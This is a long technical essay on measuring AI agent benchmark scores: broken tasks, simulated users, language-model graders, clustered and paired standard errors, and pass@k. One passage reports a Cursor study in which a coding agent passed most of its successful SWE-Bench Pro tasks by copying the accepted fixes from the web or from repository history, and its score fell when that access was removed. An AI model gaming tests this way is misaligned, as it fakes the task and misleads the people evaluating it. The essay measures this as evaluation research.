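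Stored responses remove the drift but make the test less realistic, while live-web benchmarks accumulate tasks that no agent can pass. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on 100 tasks from a live-site benchmark. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network, though a different team might have been able to reach them.

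Teams often delete such tasks, but they need a rule for deciding which ones. *RMSWeb* drops 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a popular web benchmark, as outdated and beyond repair, basing its selection on one by the company Browser Use. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use called impossible were merely difficult. An agent that solves 500 of the 643 tasks and fails all 55 disputed ones scores 78% if they are included and 85% if they are dropped.

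Many tasks in desktop benchmarks also rely on the internet, although these benchmarks run on virtual machines and should be more stable. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) used only 222 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. It excluded the Chrome browser tasks because the network connection was unreliable, and the tasks that combine several applications because files stored on an outside server were often missing.

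In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked how often problems like these lead to a wrong verdict. Two language models reviewed 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Two groups of people then reviewed all the attempts on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. In 10.7% of the 150 attempts the agent had in fact succeeded, and in another 4.7% the task was impossible.

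The causes differed between benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, 5 of 23 failures came from broken tasks, for example because a search engine returned an error and its replacement required a CAPTCHA. On OSWorld, the checking programs rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 cases. Another OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in a business database.

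These samples are small. The Wilson interval for AssistantBench runs from 10% to 42%, and the upper limit for WorkArena is 14%. The audit also covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were wrong. As a rough guide, if the 10.7% rate applied to the failures of an agent that scored 40%, its corrected score would be about 46%.

### Simulated users

Some benchmarks test whether an agent can help a customer played by a second language model. This adds ordinary run noise, because the simulated customer phrases things differently on each attempt. The score also depends on which model plays the customer.

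*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed at GPT-5.5 and changed only the model that played the user, on 375 customer-service tasks in four areas. Across seven simulators, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its score on the retail tasks alone ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each simulator had only one run, but chance can't explain the 15-point range in the averages. Their single-run standard error is about 2.2 points, so the best and worst of seven runs that differed only by chance would typically be at most 6 points apart.

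Jain and Sandhu also found that the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successful attempts. Most often it volunteered information before the agent asked, for instance by opening the conversation with a name and phone number. This had little effect on the score, but it saved the agent about one tool call per successful attempt.

Other benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of simulator. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) also tested a GPT-5.5 agent with different simulators, and the agent's scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points on one measure of success and 1.4 on another. The benchmark's builders judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies incorrect. How much the simulator matters probably depends on how much of the task it controls, so a builder has to measure the effect.

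Using the same simulator in every run removes the shift between runs but keeps any bias the simulator has. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and less varied than the people. They gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. An error bar from repeated simulated conversations applies to the agent's success rate with that simulator and may be far too narrow for human customers.

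### Language models as graders

Many tasks have no test that a program can run, so a language model grades the result. The model can give the same attempt different grades. To measure how much this adds to run noise, an evaluator can grade one set of recorded attempts several times and compare the variation in scores with the variation between complete runs.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve using tools and images to help a simulated user. An attempt passes only if the grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, approves it on five criteria. The researchers repeated complete runs three times for two agents, and separately graded fixed sets of attempts three times.

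| Agent | Standard deviation over three complete runs | Standard deviation over three gradings of the same attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

A complete run includes grading, so its true standard deviation should be at least as large as that of grading alone. In the Kimi figures, grading alone has the larger standard deviation, which shows that three runs are too few for a reliable estimate. Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources of noise are small, which seems right compared with the single-run standard error of 3.1 points for a score of 41.5% on 258 tasks. But we can't tell from these results what share of the run noise comes from the grader.

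The design of the grader also affects its consistency. Huang and colleagues graded 50 recorded attempts five times each with three versions of their grader. Scores for the same attempt had an average standard deviation of 4.5 points when the grader used one general prompt for every task. Rubrics written for each task reduced this to 2.6 points, and adding automatic checks and verification of the cited pages reduced it further to 1.4.

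If these inconsistencies are independent from one attempt to the next, the single-run standard error includes them as part of ordinary run noise. A grader that is too strict or too lenient is a bigger problem. In a study by Ma and colleagues, three experts labelled 100 attempts and passed 44 by majority vote. The grader passed 34, rejecting 12 that the experts had accepted and accepting 2 that they had rejected. It would be about as strict in the next run, so repeated grading wouldn't bring the score any closer to the experts' view.

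Changing the grader moved scores far more than rerunning the same grader did. When Ma and colleagues had a large Qwen model grade the same attempts, all ten agents scored 3 to 12 points higher. The ranking barely changed, but some gaps closed. GPT-5.4 led the agent based on Qwen 3.5-27B by 6.6 points with the Claude grader and trailed it by 0.1 with the Qwen grader. The Qwen grader seems biased towards Qwen agents. Compared with a third grader, Gemini 3.0 Flash, it gave them 6.8 points more on average and other agents only 1.3 points more.

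A hosted grader can also change without notice. Its bias would then differ between old and new runs, which would shift their scores relative to each other. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping the recorded attempts and grading old and new ones together.

### Wrong tests and leaked solutions

Some faults are the same in every run, so averaging more runs gives a more precise estimate of a success rate that is still wrong. Such faults can even make a benchmark look more reliable, because a task that no agent can pass adds no variation between runs.

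Terminal-Bench 2.0 had many such faults, and version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine had broken because outside software changed after the builders finished the benchmark, and eight gave the agent too few resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

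Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, report that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders, so the old version still ranked agents fairly well even though it was a poor guide to how many tasks each could do.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, has a similar share of bad tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public coding tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

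The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct work. Others check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even an agent that solved every sound task would need at least 10 more points from broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those points could come from tests that check too little. An agent could also pass a test that unfairly requires details missing from the task description by copying the human fix, which contains them.

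For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), a report from the coding company Cursor, Jain had a language model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had looked up the solution instead of working it out. It usually found the accepted fix on the public web, but sometimes in the project's history, which the benchmark had left in the container.

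Jain then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8's fall of 14.1 points was more than ten times the single-run standard error of its first score, which was 1.2 points. The fall was also much smaller than the share of copied solutions, which means that Opus 4.8 could solve most of those tasks without copying. Part of the fall may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

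Faults like these distort comparisons when they help some agents more than others. The older Opus 4.6 rarely benefited from looking things up, and its scores fell by less than a point without open access. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points without it.

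## Repeated runs and related tasks: counting independent observations

Some evaluators run the agent on every task several times to reduce run noise, although this can't correct a faulty test. K attempts at each of n tasks give nK results, but treating them as nK independent observations makes the error bar too narrow, because attempts at the same task share that task's difficulty. An agent that has just failed a task will probably fail it again, so we learn less from a second attempt than from an attempt at a new task.

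### Four error bars for the same results

Suppose an agent attempts each of 89 tasks five times and passes 289 of the 445 attempts, or 65%. These results are invented, but 89 is the number of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Passes out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 43 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 17 |

All five attempts gave the same result on 60 of the 89 tasks. The earlier formulas for repeated attempts give a task variance of 0.149 and a run variance of 0.081, so the ICC is 0.65.

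An analyst who pools all 445 attempts and applies the usual formula gets a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/445), or 2.3 points. Averaging within tasks first gives each task a single score of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. These 89 scores have a standard deviation of 0.406, and dividing by √89 gives a standard error of 4.3 points. This calculation needs no separate term for run noise, because the luck that remains in each five-attempt average is already part of the spread among the 89 scores.

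| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | What the error describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all attempts | 2.3 points | 61% to 69% | One attempt at each of 445 different tasks, which nobody made |
| Average within tasks first | 4.3 points | 57% to 73% | The success rate on new tasks of the same kind, estimated from all five runs |
| Run noise only | 1.3 points | 62% to 68% | The success rate on these 89 tasks, estimated from all five runs |
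| Single run | 5.1 points | 55% to 75% | The success rate on new tasks, estimated from one run that scored 65% |

The pooled standard error is too small for estimating the agent's success rate on new tasks and too large for estimating it on these 89. If many teams drew their own 89 tasks and pooled five attempts at each, only about 70% of their 95% intervals would contain the agent's true success rate. Intervals based only on run-to-run variation would contain it about 46% of the time.

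Miller calls the pooled standard error "inconsistent", meaning that it doesn't approach the right value as more data is added. With unlimited attempts at the 89 tasks, the pooled error would shrink to zero, but the real uncertainty about new tasks would never fall below the task noise of 4.1 points.

### The mistake in print

Mustahsan and colleagues, whose ICC measurements appeared earlier, recommend the pooled formula in one part of their paper and contradict it in another. Their equation 3 gives the standard error of an agent's accuracy as

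√(p(1 − p)/(nK)),

and they add that even five attempts per task make the estimate substantially more stable. Their equation 9 splits the variance of the same average into

(task variance)/n + (run variance)/(nK).

Equations 3 and 9 give different results whenever K is more than 1 and the tasks differ in difficulty. Equation 3 divides the task variance by nK, as if every attempt were at a new task, while equation 9 correctly divides it by n. Between the two equations, the paper itself warns that pooling individual attempts would violate the independence assumption.

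For GPT-5 on GAIA's 26 Level 3 questions, with 64 attempts per question, equation 3 gives a standard error of 1.2 points and equation 9 gives about 8. The published ICCs don't depend on equation 3, but anyone who used it in an evaluation script would get error bars about six times too narrow on data like these.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that the 2026 paper introducing Terminal-Bench based its confidence intervals on run noise alone, and calls this incorrect. In the example above, counting only run noise would give an error of 1.3 points instead of 4.3.

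Whether it is a mistake to base the intervals on run noise alone depends on their purpose. The critique accepts this when only a specific set of questions matters, but few people who consult Terminal-Bench care about its 89 tasks for their own sake. The intervals would be defensible if they were labeled as covering only run noise, but without that label readers will probably assume they cover more.

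The same critique applies to training curves, which plot a model's score at successive stages of its training. Every point on the curve comes from the same questions, so the fluctuations between points reflect run noise but not task noise.

### More tasks or more attempts?

Equation 9 follows from two facts. The average of K attempts at a randomly drawn task differs from μ, the success rate across the whole population, partly because the task is easier or harder than average and partly because of luck. The first difference has a variance equal to the task variance. The second has a variance of (run variance)/K, since averaging K independent attempts divides their variance by K. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks then divides both by n:

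variance of the success rate = (task variance)/n + (run variance)/(nK).

If the total number of attempts, nK, is fixed, so is the second term. The first term shrinks as n grows, so spreading the attempts over more tasks gives a smaller standard error than repeating each task more often. In the example, 445 attempts give a standard error of 4.3 points when the agent makes five at each of 89 tasks, and would give 2.3 points if it made one at each of 445 tasks.

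Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to spend 400 attempts when the task variance is five times the run variance. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks. By the same formula, one attempt at each of 400 tasks would nearly halve that lower standard error.

This advice assumes that the extra tasks already exist, as they do when a team tests its agent on a subset of a large benchmark to save money. That team should run 500 tasks once rather than 100 tasks five times. It could then repeat a random 100 of the 500 to estimate the run variance, which can't be estimated from one attempt per task. A team that has already used every available task can reduce the error only by running more attempts or paying someone to write more tasks.

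The benefit of extra attempts runs out quickly. For the 89 tasks in the example:

| Attempts per task (K) | Standard error for new tasks | Standard error for these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 4.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 4.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Unlimited | 4.1 points | 0 |

Running each task twice instead of once removes about half of the error that repetition can remove. Increasing the attempts from 10 to 20 doubles the number of runs but reduces the error by less than a tenth of a point.

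Miller's rule is to stop adding attempts once (run variance)/K is much smaller than the task variance. Setting K to ten times the ratio of run variance to task variance brings the standard error within about 5% of its minimum. The ratio in the example is 0.54, so five or six attempts are enough. In Miller's example of success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ratio is 2, which gives 20 attempts. Compared with one attempt in that example, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half.

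A team that cares only about these tasks has no such limit. It can save money by concentrating extra attempts on the 29 tasks with mixed results, as long as it averages the results within each task before averaging across tasks. Otherwise, the tasks with more attempts would count for more in the score. The other 60 tasks still need an occasional check, since an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it five times in a row 59% of the time.

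### Tasks from the same repository or template

Different tasks can also have similar results because they share a source. Several bug reports may come from one software project, or one template may generate several problems with different names and numbers. An agent that struggles with a project's testing framework may fail many of the tasks from that project.

Suppose a benchmark has groups of m tasks, each result has variance v, and any two results in a group have correlation ICC. This is the ICC for tasks within a group, a different number from the ICC for attempts within a task. The sum of m independent results would have variance mv. Correlation adds a term for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs in the group:

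variance of the group's sum = mv + m(m − 1) × ICC × v = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ICC).

The variance of the benchmark score is therefore multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ICC, which survey statisticians call the design effect, and the standard error is multiplied by its square root. The design effect ranges from 1 when the ICC is 0, where the usual formula holds, to m when the ICC is 1, where each group provides only as much information as a single task.

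Repeated attempts are a special case in which each task is a group of attempts. With five attempts per task and an ICC of 0.65, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.65 = 3.6, so the 445 attempts in the example give about as much information as 124 independent ones. Multiplying the pooled error of 2.3 points by √3.6 gives the correct error of 4.3 points.

The clustered standard error makes the same correction directly from the results, without an estimate of the ICC and without requiring groups of equal size. Miller recommends it for any evaluation whose questions come in related groups. The analyst subtracts the overall success rate p from each result, adds up these differences within each group, squares the group sums and adds the squares:

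clustered standard error = √(sum over groups of (sum of (result − p) in the group)²) / n.

If an agent attempts eight tasks in four pairs, passing both tasks in two pairs and failing both in the other two, its success rate is 50%. The deviations from that rate sum to +1 or −1 in each pair, and the squares of the four sums add up to 4. The clustered standard error is therefore √4/8, or 25 percentage points, while the usual formula gives √(0.25/8), or about 18. The clustered figure matches the standard error for four independent tasks because the second task in each pair added no information.

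The size of the correction varies widely on real data. Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on reading and mathematics benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the usual one on RACE-H, where a few questions share each reading passage. It was 1.88 times the usual one on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which has many questions per passage. MGSM has 2,500 questions in 250 groups of ten, so its ratio implies an ICC of about 0.28.

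### Forty tasks from two repositories

SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 repositories. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing tasks from few repositories affects the error, using the published task-by-task results of 129 agents. Qiu repeatedly drew subsets of 40 tasks and recorded how much each agent's score varied between subsets. The score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the 40 tasks were drawn at random from all 500, and 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two repositories. A score from the two-repository subset was as precise as one from about 26 random tasks.

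The repository ICC behind this was small, with a median of 0.034 across agents, but the number of tasks per group matters as much as how similar they are. In a group of 20 tasks, an ICC of 0.034 multiplies the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.034, or 1.65, which raises the standard deviation by 28%. Qiu measured an increase of 25%.

Problems generated from the same template are much more alike. On GSM-Symbolic, which produces variants of school mathematics problems, Qiu found an ICC of about 0.74. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The usual 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the score on the full set only 51% of the time. Adding variants of each template helps little; with 20 templates, going from five problems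 per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

The clustered standard error would seem to solve this, but it needs many groups. If all the tasks come from one repository, the differences from the average add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. Resampling whole repositories, the bootstrap version of the same idea, fails in the same way. With two repositories, each resample contains both of them or one of them twice. If the two happen to have similar success rates, the interval is very narrow, even when neither is typical of the benchmark. Qiu's nominal 95% intervals from this method had the following coverage on SWE-bench Verified:

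| How the 40 tasks were drawn | Intervals that contained the agent's score on all 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 from each of 8 repositories | 91% |
| 10 from each of 4 repositories | 82% |
| 20 from each of 2 repositories | 53% |
| 40 from 1 repository | 0% |

The missing information has to come from outside the evaluation. Qiu estimated the repository ICC from ten other agents' published results, then widened the usual interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ICC). Coverage rose to 94% or 95%, even for subsets from a single repository. Results from three earlier agents predicted how much the spread would grow nearly as well as results from ten. The correction needs no new runs if a benchmark has public task-level results, but agents differ, so a prediction for a typical agent can be wrong for a particular one.

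Drawing tasks evenly from several repositories avoids most of the problem. Subsets with five tasks from each of eight repositories varied slightly less than random ones. Much of the repository effect came from some projects having harder tasks than others. When Qiu accounted for difficulty, the median ICC fell to 0.012. Reweighting the results to match the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, however the subset was drawn.

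When all 500 tasks are run, the standard error depends on which projects the score is meant to describe. If it describes more bugs from the same 12 projects in the same proportions, the projects are fixed and the single-run standard error of 2.2 points for a score of 40% needs no widening. If it describes Python projects in general, the 12 are a small sample. With an ICC of 0.034 and the tasks spread evenly over the projects, the standard error would then be about 3.4 points, and the unequal sizes of the real projects make it larger still. Most people who quote SWE-bench scores have something like Python projects in general in mind, but the usual error bar covers only more bugs from the same 12 projects.

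A high ICC doesn't prove that a shared source caused the similarity. When Qiu grouped MATH500 problems by subject and difficulty level, the ICC was 0.40 and the factor predicted the extra variation fairly well. That variation arose only because the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw, and fixing the mix removed it. If a benchmark fixes its mix in advance, its error bars shouldn't be widened for differences between those categories.

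### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated attempts also let evaluators estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Code generation researchers adopted pass@k because a program's tests can pick out the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, which suits that setting because an agent needs to get the same request, such as a refund, right the first time for every customer. Both measures equal the ordinary success rate when k = 1, so many papers call that rate pass@1.

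If a task has c passes in K attempts, the standard estimates, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes out side by side, are

pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and k is at most K. Take a task with three passes in five attempts, and let k = 2. There are ten ways to pick two of the five attempts. In three of them both attempts passed, and in one both failed. So pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%, and pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

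Squaring the pass share would give 36% for pass^2. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average, for the same reason that the uncorrected estimate of the run variance is too low. The bias can be large with few attempts. If the true probability is 50%, pass^5 is 3.1%, but raising the pass share to the fifth power gives 11% on average with five attempts and 4.8% with 20.

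*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows with 20 attempts per task, uses the shortcut anyway because the standard estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k passes. For a task with 19 passes out of 20, the standard estimate of pass^20 is 0, which looks harsh, while the shortcut gives 36%. The shortcut may well be more sensible for a single task. Averaged over a benchmark, though, the zeros balance the high estimates for tasks that happened to pass every time, while the shortcut's bias has the same direction on every task, so it does not average out. A simpler remedy is to make many more attempts than the largest k of interest.

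To get a standard error for either measure, the analyst computes the measure for each task and divides the standard deviation of the n values by √n, as for the success rate. The table shows the results for the 89-task example, with standard errors in parentheses.

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% (4.3) | 65% (4.3) |
| 2 | 57% (4.8) | 73% (4.2) |
| 3 | 53% (5.0) | 77% (4.1) |
| 5 | 48% (5.3) | 81% (4.2) |

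At k = 2, the gap between the two measures is 16 points, exactly twice the run variance. Pass@2 and pass^2 therefore add no information to the success rate and the run variance, although both are easier to explain to a manager. The measures do add information at larger values of k, because they then depend on how the success probabilities are distributed as well as on how much they vary. The rise from 77% to 81% between pass@3 and pass@5 comes entirely from tasks that the agent passed once or twice in five attempts.

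An error bar for pass@k can omit task noise, just as one for the average can. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) generated 12 answers to each problem under each of four random seeds. For one small model on AIME 2024, they report a pass@12 of 76.67 ± 0.00, and they label the ± figure as an error over seeds. It is zero because each seed solved 23 of the 30 problems. As an estimate of performance on other problems of the same kind, the score would have a standard error of nearly 8 points if the seeds all solved the same 23.

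Related tasks are harder to handle for pass@k than for the average success rate. Qiu's correction with an outside ICC worked for the success rate but not for pass@16 on GSM-Symbolic. With 100 problems from ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated for any k above 1.

Both estimates also assume that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent's first attempt leaves a half-finished booking in the database, the agent faces a different task on its second attempt.

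*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) works out how conditions shared between runs change pass^k and pass@k while leaving the average success rate the same. Suppose an agent passes a task 30% of the time when the server is slow and 70% when it is fast, and the server is slow on half of all days. The agent passes 50% of the time on average. Two attempts on separate days both pass with probability 25%, but two attempts on the same day both pass with probability 29%. Five runs on one afternoon will therefore overestimate pass^k and underestimate pass@k for a user who returns on different days.

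### Hierarchical models as an alternative

Averaging within tasks is easy when every task has the same number of attempts and the results are grouped in only one way, but real data often don't meet these conditions. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute planned ten attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks, but had 1,565 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 789 for GPT-4.5-preview. Their paper, *HiBayES* (2025), recommends hierarchical models for such data.

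In a hierarchical model, each task's success probability comes from a distribution shared by all tasks, and each attempt passes with its task's probability. Further levels can describe repositories, subject areas or families of models. The analyst fits all the levels together, usually with Bayesian methods, to estimate the overall average and the spread at each level, with an interval for each estimate.

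Luettgau and colleagues found that on most GAIA tasks the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A plain binomial model, which gives similar tasks a single success probability, can't produce this pattern. In the example of 89 tasks, an agent with a 65% chance of passing each task would be expected to pass about 10 tasks all five times and fail fewer than one all five times. The agent actually passed 43 all five times and failed 17 all five times. A beta-binomial model draws each task's probability from a Beta distribution. With a mean of 0.65 and an ICC of 0.65, it predicts 43 and 17. It also fitted the GAIA data better than the binomial model, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent evaluations.

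The beta-binomial model also estimates the success probability of single tasks, and a developer deciding which tasks to trust an agent with can rely on these estimates more than on the raw pass rates. With the values above, the estimate is about 97% for a task passed five times out of five, since five passes don't prove that the agent will always pass. For a task with no passes, it is about 6%. Each estimate moves from the raw result towards the average of all tasks, and it moves further when there are fewer attempts.

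*Don't Pass@k* (2025) takes a related Bayesian approach without a shared distribution over tasks. It gives each problem's outcomes their own prior and reports the average with a credible interval. On mathematics competitions, its rankings of models stabilized with fewer samples than rankings by pass@k did. But because the method doesn't model how the problems were drawn, its interval describes only those problems and leaves out task noise.

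The standard error of an ordinary success rate doesn't need a hierarchical model when every task has the same number of attempts. The luck that remains after averaging a task's attempts is still in the task averages, so the task-level standard error, 4.3 points in the example, already includes it. Luettgau and colleagues argue that averaging repeats before the analysis removes their variance and makes overconfident results more likely, but that doesn't apply to this standard error. The case for modelling is stronger when the number of attempts varies a lot, when several kinds of grouping overlap, or when the evaluator wants estimates for individual tasks.

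Using a hierarchical model can also unintentionally change the quantity being estimated. In a worked example from *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is 78%, but the hierarchical model's overall estimate lies halfway between the two areas because the model gives them equal weight. Luettgau and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it may be what a reader wants.

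NIST's work supports a similar kind of model, the generalized linear mixed model, with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. When the mixed model's assumptions fit the data, its estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions were close to the simple averages and had narrower intervals. The analysis also separates inconsistency in a language model's answers to the same question from differences in difficulty between questions. The language models averaged about 83% both on a set of word problems about tables and on a set of logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently, and the table questions varied more in difficulty.

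The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. NIST notes that the models provide some ways to check those assumptions, which can also reveal problems with a benchmark's design. However, none of the three benchmarks tests agents, and Luettgau and colleagues found that a standard model fits poorly to all-or-nothing results like those agents produce. An evaluator who uses a mixed model for agents should at least compare the numbers of always-passed and always-failed tasks it predicts with the numbers observed.

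A hierarchical model can't make up for a lack of groups either. With tasks from only two repositories, the results provide almost no information about how much repositories vary, so the width of the interval depends largely on the prior. A vague prior gives a very wide interval, which reflects the real uncertainty. A prior based on earlier agents' results, like the ICC that Qiu borrowed from them, gives a narrower interval, but it is reliable only to the extent that the new agents resemble the earlier ones.

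## Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Most people look up a success rate to compare it with another. The difference between two scores has its own standard error, which is usually smaller if the analyst can pair the two agents' results on each task.

### The error from two separate scores

Suppose agent A passes 325 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 340, so A scores 65% and B scores 68%. Each score has a single-run standard error of 2.1 points. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the unpaired standard error of the difference is

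√(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The standard error of B's lead is 3.0 points, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from −2.8 to 8.8 points. This interval would be correct if the agents had attempted two separate random sets of tasks.

Many readers instead check whether the two scores' intervals overlap, as 61% to 69% and 64% to 72% do here. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, meaning that equally good agents would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. But *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, points out that a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart (2 × 1.96), but an unpaired difference is significant from 2.77 (√2 × 1.96). With standard errors of 2.1 points, a gap of 6 to 8 points is therefore significant although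 the intervals overlap.

The mistake is common in ecology, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists it among the false readings of confidence intervals. In simulations reported in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether intervals overlap came closest to matching a 5% significance test when the intervals were 84% rather than 95%.

### Subtracting the results task by task

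Scores often vary much more across tasks than across agents. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that talk with simulated users, ran eleven agents on the same 72 tasks. Its main score had a standard deviation of 0.283 across tasks and only 0.073 across agents. When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard set of tasks lowers both scores and may hardly change the gap between them.

A paired analysis uses this by subtracting A's result from B's on each task. The paired difference is 1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes and 0 if they get the same result. Let a be the share of tasks that only A passes and b the share that only B passes. The average difference is b − a and the average squared difference is a + b, so the variance is a + b − (b − a)² and

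paired standard error = √((a + b − (b − a)²) / n).

Suppose the 500 results break down like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 290 | 35 |
| A fails | 50 | 125 |

Then a is 0.07, b is 0.10 and the paired standard error is 1.8 points. The 95% interval for B's lead narrows to −0.6 to 6.6 points. An unpaired analysis would need about 2.6 times as many tasks to be as precise.

The paired error depends heavily on how many tasks only one of the agents passed. If A alone had passed 5 tasks and B alone had passed 20, the scores would still be 65% and 68% and their intervals would overlap just as much. But the paired error would be 1.0 point, and B's 3-point lead would be clearly significant.

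Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

In the table the correlation is 0.62. With a correlation of 0, the formula gives the unpaired error. Miller illustrates how pairing reduces variance with two models whose scores have no run noise, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller puts the reduction at a third, but this is an arithmetic error. Each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12.

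### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, from 1947, asks whether the disagreements favour one agent more than chance would explain. Its null hypothesis is that the agents have equal success rates, in which case each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. In the example the agents disagree on 85 tasks. If each disagreement were a fair coin toss, B would win 42.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. B won 50, which is 1.63 standard deviations more. In terms of the counts,

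z = (50 − 35) / √(50 + 35) = 1.63.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, so two equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The formula omits the 415 tasks on which the agents agree because they favour neither agent. Dividing the 3-point gap by its paired error also gives 1.63. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that these two methods and the bootstrap, which resamples the tasks, nearly always agree.

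Software offers several versions of the test. The exact version uses binomial probabilities and gives p = 0.128 here. The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts and gives 0.129. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.105.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact and corrected versions gave false positives only about 2% of the time on average, so they also miss more real differences. The plain version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 points. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and was almost as good as the plain version at finding real differences. Fagerland and colleagues therefore advise against ever reporting the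 exact or corrected version, although Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the corrected one for comparing agents. The choice matters most when there are few disagreements. If there are five and B wins them all, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.063 and the mid-p version gives 0.031.

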